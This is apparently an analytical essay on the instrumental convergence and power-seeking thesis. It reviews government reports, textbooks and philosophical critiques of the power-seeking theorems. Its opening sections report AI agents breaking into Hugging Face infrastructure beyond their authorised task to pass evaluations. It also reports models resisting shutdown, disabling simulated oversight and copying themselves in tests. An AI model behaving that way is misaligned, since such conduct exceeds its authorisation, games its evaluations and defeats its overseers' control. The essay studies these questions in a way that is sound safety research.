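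Conflicting instructions explain much less here than in the shutdown tests. Agents often wrote that they were exceeding their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Some refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product.

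### Predicted, or misnamed?

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible. He thought the investigation read like a story that critics would have dismissed as too neat. He lists instrumental convergence, by which he means the agents' efforts to gain general knowledge and capability, as a clear but secondary motive, and the motive labels support that ranking.

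The economist Joshua Gans had been an optimist about AI who doubted the theoretical argument that a superintelligence might destroy humanity to make paperclips. He had argued that people should wait for evidence of harm before holding back AI. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) writes that this position obliges him to change his mind when the evidence arrives, and that after reading the investigation he thinks it has.

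The prediction was more accurate in general than in its details. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and lists what she hadn't expected. She had assumed, for example, that the agents were stealing the answers to their tasks. Someone who knew Omohundro's list only as a set of urges would also have expected agents to try to keep their runs going, and would have been more surprised than someone who remembered that survival was only a means to other goals.

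Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the attack "the rogue AI incident". In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) argues that the word "rogue" unhelpfully makes software sound human, and that it works well in headlines but tends to hide important issues. One such issue is that OpenAI wasn't running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

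Moody takes the incident seriously, reporting growing calls from researchers for a slowdown and conceding that it is hard to describe agents pressing each other to accept "sacrifices" except in human terms. Most of the agents were still trying to pass the test, though by forbidden means, whereas "rogue" suggests that they had given up their assigned goal for one of their own. The word does have some basis, since one agent observed that it and its peers had "diverged" from their original task. Arepo, who rejects the concept of instrumental convergence altogether, also criticises its use to explain the attack.

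### Evidence without a theorem

The incident supports the pursuit claim for the systems involved, because agents went after access and credentials that they thought would be useful. Suppose someone was unsure whether trained agents pursue such things often or rarely, and thought an incident like this had a 50% chance of occurring by now if they often do and a 10% chance if they rarely do. Learning of the incident should multiply that person's odds in favour of "often" by five.

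They shouldn't multiply by five again for each of the 700 agents, because the attack came mainly from one model, and its agents read the same messages and followed each other's lead. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, but the incident is closer to one observation than to 533.

This reasoning doesn't use a theorem. The 2021 result concerns optimal policies for agents that see their whole situation, but the agents in July came from particular training runs and acted on a false belief about how OpenAI would score them. An agent that knew there was no second check would not have had that reason to attack Hugging Face.

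EA Crux Project's *Power-Seeking AI* conflates the theorems with evidence from shutdown tests, describing o3's test results as "theoretical predictions manifesting in current frontier systems". It also concludes from the theorems that power-seeking comes from the mathematics of optimisation and not from "implementation flaws". But if the figures in its table are right, implementation matters a great deal, because the rate of shutdown resistance was 79% in some models and 0% in models that Anthropic trained by another method.

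The incident is less direct evidence about how agents respond to shutdown. Many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process probably killed their runs without warning. If so, those agents never had to choose whether to obey or resist a shutdown order.

It also doesn't establish the catastrophic pursuit claim, since the agents were seeking a passing score, not control over humanity. Moody quotes Cotra's view that, measured from the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. That is an experienced investigator's judgement about where the trend is heading and deserves weight, but the agents' recorded motives don't prove it.

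### Power-seeking with no further purpose

A model might also seek power when this serves no other goal. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, notes that the usual scenarios concern rational power-seeking, in which an AI acts only if it has a plausible chance of success. But reinforcement learning could leave a model with a tendency to seek power for its own sake. So could persona selection, in which training brings out one of the characters that a model has learned from text. The corresponding explanations for self-preservation are a trained disposition and imitation.

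Taylor worries that models can be very good at self-contained tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a step helps a larger plan. A model could then carry out dangerous steps in a plan that has no chance of succeeding. Taylor expects this risk to arrive before the risk from rational power-seeking.

The Hugging Face attack was partly like this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and were acting on a broad hope of finding something interesting. But most still hoped it would help them or their peers to pass, so for them the attack was a means to an end, even if a badly chosen one. Taylor's case is a model that would have wanted the access even if it weren't useful. Someone who has learned that AI seeks power only because power is useful might conclude that a model with no chance of winning won't try, but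 they would be wrong about a model like Taylor's.

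## Power-seeking in government reports and policy documents

Governments and their advisers mostly discuss power-seeking under the heading of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". An AI that seeks power could cause this, but so could people who hand decisions to software and then stop checking it, so a warning about loss of control isn't always a claim that AI will seek power. When official documents do make that claim, their wording is often more cautious than the research behind it, though press releases and news stories tend to leave out some of the caution.

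### The UK's 2023 discussion paper

In October 2023, shortly before the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that does not state government policy. Its case for expecting AI to seek power takes two sentences. The first is "Many possible unintended goals would be advanced by reducing human control", with a footnote citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to the second, future systems "may consistently take actions that advance their goals", so a system with such a goal "might" be disposed to reduce human control without being told to. Its footnote cites Ngo and colleagues and Carlsmith.

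The paper's two sentences state the usefulness claim and the pursuit claim separately, with separate sources. Bostrom thought many agents "likely" to pursue convergent goals, but the paper says only that they "might". A reader could accept both sentences and still think power-seeking AI improbable.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, cites Carlsmith and Ngo et al. among its main sources on power-seeking. Both argue mainly in prose, and the review doesn't rely on the theorems on this topic.

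The UK government paper also reports that some researchers doubt anyone can assess such scenarios, while others, including Russell, think this scenario is the default result of how AI is developing. The discussion ends by calling catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The paper mentions self-preservation as an objective that a "bad actor" might give a system. Self-preservation would then be a final goal supplied by a person, which is misuse rather than instrumental convergence.

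Shorter official accounts left out most of this. The UK government web page that introduces the paper mentions "dangers around misuse, social harms, and loss of control" without noting that loss of control is disputed. The government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, went further and presented this disputed hypothesis about future systems as a present danger. It described the paper as covering the risks that frontier AI systems "currently present, including societal harms, misuse and loss of control", but the paper itself judged that the relevant capabilities of the time were "not sufficient to pose significant risks".

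At the summit, a roundtable on loss of control led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries*, the participants considered the AI systems of 2023 "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting and generally failed when asked to plan over time.

### The mathematics in the International AI Safety Report

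Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared assessment of the evidence, and independent experts have since written one interim and two full editions of the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the latest edition, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Readers can easily mistake it for a government report. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, for example, introduces it as a publication of the UK's AI Security Institute, which provided the secretariat.

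The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) relies on the mathematics more than the UK paper did. It says mathematical findings suggest that many idealised agents could tend to "seek power" by accumulating resources, interfering with oversight and avoiding deactivation. It cites six works together for this claim, including the 2021 and 2022 theorems, without specifying which work supports which behaviour. Turner and colleagues only conjectured the part about resources.

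The sentence before it has a similar problem. It cites four works, including the off-switch game, for the finding that many goal-directed agents would hinder human attempts to interfere with them. The game supports this for a robot that is certain of its goal, but its best-known result is that a robot unsure what a rational human wants has reason not to disable its off switch.

The interim report then gives two good reasons for caution. Most of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can influence which goals a system acquires. Gallow's philosophical work also suggests that a random goal doesn't imply all of the listed behaviours. The report slightly garbles the first point by describing systems "trained using" a random goal, since the 2021 paper doesn't model training. Still, few research papers that cite the theorems include either caveat.

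The version of the passage in the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* no longer mentions resources, the off-switch game or Gallow. It relies mainly on Krakovna and Kramar, and lists the 2021 and 2022 theorems among "closely related results".

| Krakovna and Kramar's proof | The *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|
| Counts the goals that fit an agent's training | "most possible ways to generalise from training inputs" |
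| Treats all those goals as equally likely | States the assumption and calls it wrong |
| The agent pursues its learned goal optimally | The system is "sufficiently capable" and goal-directed |
| No reward is negative | Not mentioned |
| The agent chooses between shutting down and going elsewhere | The system undermines control or otherwise seeks power |

The last row matters most because the same section elsewhere lists deception, persuasion and cyberattacks among the capabilities that could undermine control, while Krakovna and Kramar's agent only avoids a shutdown state. The missing condition on rewards also matters, because the result can reverse without it.

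The report's informal explanation also doesn't match the proof. It gives the "core intuition" as the idea that an overseer might interfere with a system's goal, and illustrates this with Russell's coffee robot, but no overseer appears in the proof. The overseer argument is closer to Omohundro's. It may be a good one, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The report does specify that fetching coffee is the robot's "sole goal", a condition that many retellings of Russell's line omit.

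In the next paragraph, the report says that the findings "do not directly imply that control-undermining behaviour is likely in practice". It adds that nobody yet understands well, or can directly observe, what it means for a general-purpose AI model to have goals. This is more cautious than some of the research, such as Turner and Tadepalli's forecast about trained agents in the real world. A politician who cited the passage as proof that AI will resist control would be ignoring these caveats.

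### From theorems to laboratory tests

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) left the mathematical passage out of the loss-of-control section in the second full edition, published in February. They organised the section around three conditions: a system must be capable of undermining control, have a propensity to do so, and work in an environment that gives it the opportunity. They write that a misaligned system might resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. Headlines about a "survival drive" did not present staying on as a means to an end in this way.

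The reports also include details of the experiments that news stories tend to drop. They mention that the models that disabled simulated oversight mechanisms had been instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs". When they describe a model copying itself to new servers, they explain that this happened in a laboratory and that researchers had presented the files to the model as its own.

Tests like these are better evidence of what existing models do than a theorem is, but they don't replace the reason the theorem was meant to give for expecting the same behaviour from very different systems. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is still too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and propensities would "scale and generalise" to loss of control.

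Some of the report's assessment has dated quickly. It covers evidence published before December 2025, and one subheading reads "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". Seven months after that cut-off, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack wasn't loss of control by the report's definition, because people could still regain control. But the report's account of what "current" agents can't do should no longer be read as a description of agents in late 2026.

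*AI Safety Report 2026*, an article about this edition on the German technology news site heise, reported that AI systems had improved in autonomous operation and that "the risk of loss of control still exists". The edition's executive summary also mentions the improvement, but adds in the same sentence that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Both statements can be true, because a risk from future systems can exist today. But someone who reads only the news story will probably think the risk comes from systems already in use.

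The executive summary's entry on loss of control omits the disagreement among experts, which is prominent in the full section.

### What experts believe

When official writers can't establish how likely something is, they often report what experts think of it. Such a report can be accurate even if the experts are wrong. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for members of the UK Parliament's upper house, quotes the AI minister Kanishka Narayan, who said that many experts take the possibility seriously and that it "warrants close attention". The Library's own wording is stronger. It says that current and previous governments have "acknowledged the risk", which implies that they consider the risk real, whereas Narayan only described expert opinion and recommended paying attention to the possibility.

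Small changes in wording make such opinion hard to follow over time. In all its editions, the international report describes some experts as finding loss of control implausible. It describes those who think the danger worth preparing for in changing terms:

- In 2024, some of them saw it as a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved consideration because it would be so severe.
- In January 2025, the corresponding group saw it as a "modest-likelihood" risk.
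- In February 2026, such experts thought the scenarios "sufficiently likely that they merit attention".

None of these phrases comes with a number. Opinion may have shifted, or different people may simply have edited the sentence.

Something similar happened to a 2023 public statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and company leaders, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The UK's discussion paper cites it as an example of expert concern about losing control. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* notes that the statement doesn't explicitly mention loss of control. Eight months later, the January 2025 edition names loss of control among the concerns that led people to sign. That is surely true of some signatories, but the statement doesn't show how many, and others may have been thinking of engineered diseases.

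### Naming a hazard in a rule

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's definition of loss of control, which covers risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the code, these risks "may emerge" from causes that include self-improvement, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking behaviour.

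Those three causes would fit easily into Omohundro's or Bostrom's account, but the code lists them as things for companies to look for and makes neither man's claim about them. It doesn't predict that models will seek power, or even that power would be useful to them. Similarly, a building code can require engineers to check whether a bridge would survive an earthquake without predicting one. Engineers estimate how likely an earthquake is as part of the check, so the rule can be written before anyone knows the answer.

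The definition also depends on what people can do, regardless of what a model is trying to achieve. If people can't reliably shut a model down, the definition applies whether the model is protecting its task or misreading its instructions, though only the first would be an example of instrumental convergence. The rule would therefore still cover some cases even if the thesis were completely refuted.

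A document can also name a hazard as an open question. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, lists "Loss-of-control risk assessment" among its research priorities. Anyone who cites the code or the consensus as official recognition that AI seeks power is treating an instruction to investigate as a finding.

### How strong the evidence has to be

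Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may do harm, waste money or entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may act too late and leave society exposed.

The evidence needed to justify a measure depends on what the measure costs and what it might prevent. Suppose a testing rule costs €20 million a year and would halve the chance of an accident that does €100 billion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 1 in 2,500 a year. A ban that costs €10 billion a year and would prevent the accident altogether is worth it only if the chance is above 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 should therefore support the tests and oppose the ban. Both decisions require some reason to think the chance is 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in a million, but that reason doesn't have to be a theorem.

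Thorstad argues that the "unprecedented level of international concern" about existential risk from AI needs "a correspondingly strong argument". His examples of that concern are the Bletchley summit, more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. The argument from power-seeking is widely thought to be one of the two main arguments for existential risk from AI. Thorstad thinks its leading versions fail, and that the other argument, based on a prediction of runaway self-improvement, also has serious problems.

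He is right that expert worry can't substitute for evidence indefinitely, and the interim report acknowledges that expert opinion "cannot replace research". If many of the worried experts were persuaded by the power-seeking argument, a flaw in it should also lower confidence in their estimates. Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any precaution if no one checks how the probability was estimated.

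But not all of Thorstad's examples are evidence of concern about power-seeking. He describes the Bletchley summit as a meeting to address existential risks. Its official scope, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* quotes, also included misuse, such as criminals using AI for biological or cyber attacks. Even loss of control can have causes other than power-seeking. In the January 2025 report, these include a person deliberately instructing a system to resist interference, and competition pushing companies to delegate decisions they would rather keep.

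Some policies also need stronger arguments than others. A government would need good support for something like the catastrophic pursuit claim to justify halting AI development because machines will otherwise disempower humanity. It would need much less to justify requiring a company to test whether its model can be shut down, and the resistance to shutdown that Palisade found in three leading models is probably enough.

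## Encyclopedias, textbooks and courses

A student or legislator who wants to know what instrumental convergence is will probably look for a short explanation before reading a paper. MIT's *Week 4*, the page for one session of a course, lists its readings in that order. The five core readings include a 2018 video on instrumental convergence by Robert Miles and an article on a related thesis from AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site. Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers are listed separately as recommended readings. A student who does only the core reading therefore learns the thesis from other people's explanations, and none of the five readings is by a critic of it.

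Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook repeats an example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Minsky suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics, "might end up taking over all the resources of Earth" to build supercomputers. People proved the hypothesis with AI's help in November 2026, and no AI took over Earth's resources. That outcome would contradict the textbook if it had said "would", but it is consistent with "might".

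### Three introductions compared

Introductions differ mainly in how firmly they move from the usefulness claim to the pursuit claim. The EA Forum's entry makes the step in its second sentence. AISafety.info has two versions of its article *What is instrumental convergence?*, one posted on LessWrong and another, apparently later, prepared for its own website. In his 2025 university textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks treats the step as an open question.

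| Text | Which goals | Which agents | How likely | Objections | The theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Forum, first sentence | "a wide range" | "a broad class of advanced AI systems" | "expected" | None | Not mentioned |
| EA Forum, second sentence | Not specified | "all intelligent agents" | "would converge" | None | Not mentioned |
| AISafety.info, on LessWrong | "a wide variety" | "sufficiently advanced" systems | "would pursue" | None | In a separate article |
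| *What is instrumental convergence?*, website version | "a wide variety" | "intelligent agents" | "would share" | None | In a separate article |
| Hendrycks | "many different" | Agents in general | "might converge" | Cost, delay, retaliation, the agent's values | Not described |

### How "all" got into an entry

According to its edit history, the EA Forum's entry began as a single sentence about an "alleged overlap" in the goals of "a broad class of future artificial agents". Someone later added a sentence about goals on which "all intelligent agents would converge", reasoning that no agent can achieve any goal in the future without first preserving its own existence, and that virtually any goal requires resources. A later edit cut this reasoning, including the hedge "virtually", and added goal preservation to the list, but kept the word "all".

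The reason was worth keeping because readers could have tested it. People leave money in their wills to causes that can only succeed after their deaths, and an AI could likewise hand its task to another program. An agent can therefore sometimes achieve a goal without surviving, so "all" is too strong. The goal that the later edit added is also open to dispute. The philosophy paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

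The entry's second sentence begins with "Commonly expected", so the editors may have meant to report what people expect, not endorse it. The first sentence still presents the overlap as a hypothesis, although another edit replaced "alleged" with the more neutral "hypothesised". But "all" is doubtful even as a report of common opinion. An early version of the entry cited Bostrom's 2012 paper, whose thesis is about many agents.

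### From going to college to seizing the world

Both versions of AISafety.info's article use the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. In the middle of the LessWrong version, AISafety.info writes that the AI "will be motivated to protect itself" and "will try to avoid having its goals changed". The website version adds a hedge there, listing goals that such an AI "would likely pursue".

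The LessWrong version of *What is instrumental convergence?* ends by comparing AI with people, who want many different things but often converge on making money or going to college. The website version also drops this comparison and ends by defining the thesis to mean that any AI with goals "would by default want to seize control of the world". "By default" keeps Omohundro's exception for drives that someone counteracts, but the sentence makes the catastrophic pursuit claim part of the definition, when that claim needs its own argument.

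The argument just before it is that more resources, more power and fewer threats all raise the probability of success, whatever the agent is trying to do. That leaves out the risk of trying to get them. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of finishing its task, and control of the world would raise this to 99.9%. If an attempt to seize control works half the time, and people shut down any AI that fails, trying lowers the AI's chance of finishing to about 50%. The attempt is worthwhile only if it works more than 99.1% of the time. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would have such good odds can still defend the conclusion, but it then depends heavily on a claim about the AI's abilities.

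An introduction can be just as alarming without this step. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* warns that AI systems "may" develop dangerous long-term goals, "may" seek power to pursue them and "may even aim to disempower humanity". Readers can judge each possibility separately. Someone who gives each one a 50% chance, assuming the one before it has happened, would put the chance of all three at one in eight.

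### A textbook with room for objections

Hendrycks gives the coffee robot and several other examples of power-seeking, and then calls the claim that power is useful "mostly tautological". If power means the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, of course it helps with achieving goals. The more interesting question, he writes, is whether it is rational to seek power, and he gives several reasons why it might not be:

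- A robot sent out for a carton of milk could use more money or political influence, but it will be back sooner if it just gets the milk.
- A driver could avoid traffic by becoming president and travelling with a motorcade, but it is easier to avoid the rush hour.
- Other agents may retaliate against one that seeks too much power, as countries do.
- An agent with ethical restrictions may reject the means it would have to use.

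Hendrycks also describes an AI that protects a sensitive database on the server it runs on. If it detects an intruder, its best move may be to shut down the server and itself, especially if it expects people to understand why and restore it. This agent has an ordinary, useful goal, so it is a better counterexample to "all" than an agent whose only goal is to be off.

Hendrycks then offers a different argument for expecting power-seeking, borrowed from structural realism, a theory of international relations. In this theory, states compete for power, whatever their values, because no higher authority will protect them from each other. An AI working for criminals might be in a similar position, because it couldn't turn to the police. The argument applies only to an agent that wants to preserve itself, has no protector, can be harmed, plans rationally for the long term and can't be sure what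 others intend. He warns that these conditions may not always hold.

But to support the first of them, he writes that instrumental convergence "suggests AI systems will pursue self-preservation". Five pages earlier, he says only that agents "might" converge on such goals, and by the end of the paragraph he says only that the condition may hold "for some AI agents". A student who quotes the "will" sentence alone will be making a stronger claim than the chapter supports.

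Students who go on to the theorems will also find "power" defined differently. Hendrycks prefers a measure he calls prospective power, which adds up the impact an agent is expected to have, with later impact counting less. Suppose two agents have identical options, but one has an impact of 1 at every step and the other never does anything. With a discount rate of 0.9, the first has a prospective power of 10 and the second has none. Both have the same POWER, the quantity in the 2021 theorem, because POWER depends on what an optimal agent could do from their position. A proof that agents tend to move to states with high POWER therefore doesn't establish how much impact those agents will have.

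### A dispute about a summary of the theorems

AISafety.info's *What are the power-seeking theorems?*, by Jannes Elstner, is a one-page account for beginners. Its central claim is that "most reward functions incentivize" reinforcement learning agents to seek power, stay alive and keep "as many options as possible". "Most reward functions" is right, but the claim omits that the theorems concern optimal policies, and it leaves out every condition on the environment. "As many options as possible" is also false where gaining an extra option requires a detour.

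Elstner also explains that shutdown is a state of low power because "it's rarely rewarding for an agent to die". The 2021 theorem does not assume this. Shutdown has less POWER only because an agent there has no options left to choose between. Without this distinction, a beginner might object that the theorem assumes a fear of death from the start.

The article also says that the theorems predict more of this behaviour as agents become more advanced, but Turner and Tadepalli speculated about this and did not prove it. One of the article's caveats understates the theorems by limiting them to reinforcement learning agents. The 2022 result covers any decision procedure that a change of parameters can redirect in the right way. Another caveat, that the theorems "do not prove our certain doom", is true but weak, since a reader could accept it and still believe that the theorems prove doom is very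 likely.

In August 2023, CarolusRenniusVitellius criticised the article in a comment on markov's *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), a LessWrong post announcing new pages on the site, which then had about 20,000 visitors a month. The commenter's main point was that the theorems describe a whole collection of possible agents. They show that an agent picked at random from this collection will tend to seek power, which is "weaker than proving that an agent will likely seek power". Developers don't pick agents at random, but use methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training, to make some outcomes much more likely than others.

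The commenter illustrated this with a game in which an agent decides at each step whether to stop or continue. Each possible reward function rewards stopping at only one step. Suppose the game has a million steps and the agent has reached step 436. Of the reward functions, 435 reward stopping at steps that have already passed, one favours stopping now, and 999,564 favour continuing. But a designer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can choose the one reward function that rewards it, however many others favour continuing.

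Elstner disagreed with other parts of the criticism, with some justification. The commenter had said that the article defined power incorrectly and that the theorems used something closer to the number of states an agent can reach. Elstner replied by quoting the 2022 paper, which, like the article, defines power in terms of average optimal value. Elstner also pointed out that the 2022 paper isn't about trained agents.

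Elstner agreed with the main point about Turner's work, but thought that Krakovna and Kramar's result improved on that work by not picking reward functions at random. The commenter accepted that their result points more directly to particular agents, but replied that it still relies on counting and on there being one shutdown state and many other states to return to. That reply is sound, because Krakovna and Kramar treat all the goals that fit the training as equally likely.

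Elstner could fairly have added that the article never says an agent will probably seek power. Its central sentence is about reward functions. But the next sentence describes the behaviour as "more probable" in advanced agents, and a newcomer has no reason to notice the shift from counting goals to predicting what agents will do. The exchange ended with Elstner inviting suggestions and the commenter offering to add a short caveat to the draft.

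### What a short definition can leave out

A one-sentence definition can leave out Bostrom's list, his examples and the particular exceptions, provided that its wording allows for exceptions. "Many agents" allows for the AI that shuts down its server, and "all agents" doesn't. Lack of space is no excuse here, since "many" is one letter longer than "all". An introductory text could define the thesis like this:

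The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, would help with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

"Therefore" marks the inference, so a reader can accept the first half and question the second.

The theorem is harder to shorten because most of its conditions are technical. It is easier to describe only the result about shutdown, which is the one people usually want:

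In a simple mathematical model where an agent can settle permanently into shutdown or any of several other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most possible reward functions, provided the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward.

This sentence doesn't need the word "symmetries", because any one of the other states can be matched with shutdown, so the description already implies the symmetry. It also avoids "power", which would need a definition. If there is room for a second sentence, it should give the caveat that the commenter wanted: the theorem is a count of reward functions, and doesn't give the probability that a real AI would resist being switched off.

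## Whether usefulness implies pursuit: the philosophical critiques

Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to pursue from what would be useful to it, and several philosophers have recently examined that step. Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help with many ends, but doesn't plan to become a billionaire, since the attempt would take more time than the money is worth and might fail. The common claim that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to gain resources can mean either that having them would help it or that pursuing them would be its best choice. The first claim is much easier to defend, but an argument for catastrophe depends on the second.

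Some defenders reply that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the drawbacks wouldn't matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems half right. Greater ability reduces the time a plan takes and the chance that it fails, whatever the agent wants, but how much the agent minds losing an hour or running a 1% risk depends on its desires.

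David Thorstad argues that the 2021 theorem doesn't show that usefulness implies pursuit, even though an optimal agent by definition does whatever best serves its reward function.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raised five objections to using such theorems as an argument for catastrophe. One was the "wise fool problem": people who use the theorems imagine agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning that can't even account for human thought. By the June 2026 revision, Thorstad had reorganised the case around three objections.

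The first objection is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. A result about avoiding shutdown would be a reason to doubt that people could switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not a reason to expect an AI to try in the first place.

Thorstad considers two ways to connect the theorem to disempowerment. First, an agent that wants to keep its options open might take everything it can, so that nobody else can close them. But Gallow points out that a world without people could offer fewer options, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. The second way relies on the finding that agents tend to seek POWER, the technical quantity in the 2021 paper. But an agent with more POWER is only better placed to achieve its own goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

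A third possible connection is that an agent might see the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to avoid being switched off. Thorstad grants that this connection would work if its premise were true. Whether the premise holds depends on the agent's situation. A program that a single operator can switch off might only need to deceive that operator, while one that a whole society was determined to stop might need to do far more. The theorem doesn't include operators or societies, so we can't use it to predict which case to expect.

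### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that a designer could remove the threat by changing the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, like counting sheep.

In the earlier example with rooms A and B and one shutdown state, shutdown was best in a third of the equally counted arrangements. Now replace shutdown with ten different dormant end states, and give the twelve end states twelve different rewards. Each end state has the highest reward in one-twelfth of the arrangements, so a dormant state is best in ten-twelfths of them, or 83%. By the reasoning that led us to expect resistance to shutdown, we should now expect the agent to go dormant.

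If a defender of the theorem accepts this, the danger has an easy remedy, because we can give AI systems a Dreamland. The defender could instead say that an intelligent agent would see that the ten ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it gives up the counting argument. If ten dormant states can matter no more to an agent than one, we can infer little about whether the agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

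The first answer is less damaging than it looks, because the remedy would make the agent useless to its owner, who wanted it to work until told to stop. An agent that prefers Dreamland to everything else will go there at once. Still, Thorstad only needs the example to show that the count depends on how the modeller specifies the environment.

A defender might also object that the example is rigged, since a machine in room A could count sheep too. If each active room has the same ten ways of counting sheep, there are twenty active end states and ten dormant ones, and dormancy is again best in a third of the arrangements. If the modeller instead merges each set of ten into one end state, the share is still a third. So the original figure holds as long as the modeller treats active and dormant states alike.

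The argument fails if the agent cares about some differences between outcomes and not others. If it cares only whether it is running, rooms A and B count as one outcome, and shutdown is best half the time. If it cares about a thousand details of the rooms and none of Dreamland's, shutdown is hardly ever best. The defender therefore has to say which differences matter to the agent, but the argument was supposed to work without knowing that.

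### Values that could have been otherwise

Thorstad's last objection is that facts about reassigned rewards are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts only on the values it has. The theorem would still be worrying if slightly different training could have given a shutdown-seeking agent one of the reassigned rewards instead.

To show that this needn't be so, Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping is best in only a quarter of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions. But adding these options doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime.

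This works well against the counting argument. It is less reassuring about machines. We know from long experience that most upbringings produce people who would rather help than rob, but the two sides disagree about how reliably training does the same for AI. Thorstad offers some evidence, using a case Russell imagined in which a superintelligence gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do that, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

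The answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. Thorstad's own 2024 paper distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and a system can have the understanding without enough motivation to act on it. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents often wrote that they were exceeding their task.

Thorstad's argument about degree is stronger. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. A catastrophe requires an agent that cares far too little about people losing control, or one that wants something else enough to outweigh that loss. The well-known training failures don't come close to that degree of misalignment. For example, researchers rewarded a system for the height of the top of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it turned the red brick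 on its end instead.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow grants Bostrom more than Thorstad does. He supposes that people build a superintelligent agent, Sia, without designing its desires, and that we should therefore treat those desires as a random draw from all possible ones. He then asks which choices Sia would probably make.

A desire function gives each possible world a number for how well that world would satisfy Sia. Gallow puts three conditions on the draw:

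- We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well, before we know anything about its desires.
- A world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences. This holds even if one act is exterminating humanity and the other is dancing the Macarena.

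With three or more acts to choose from, Sia is slightly biased towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, another to either of two worlds on the toss of a coin, and a third to any of four worlds with equal probability. A gamble averages over worlds that Sia may love or hate, so its value tends to be middling, and a middling act is rarely the best of three. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, Sia chooses the certain act about 38% of the time, the coin toss 33% and the four-way gamble 29%, the same percentages Gallow uses as an illustration. He sees no reason to think this bias favours gaining resources or technology, and it may count against improving one's own mind, since nobody can be sure what an improved mind will choose.

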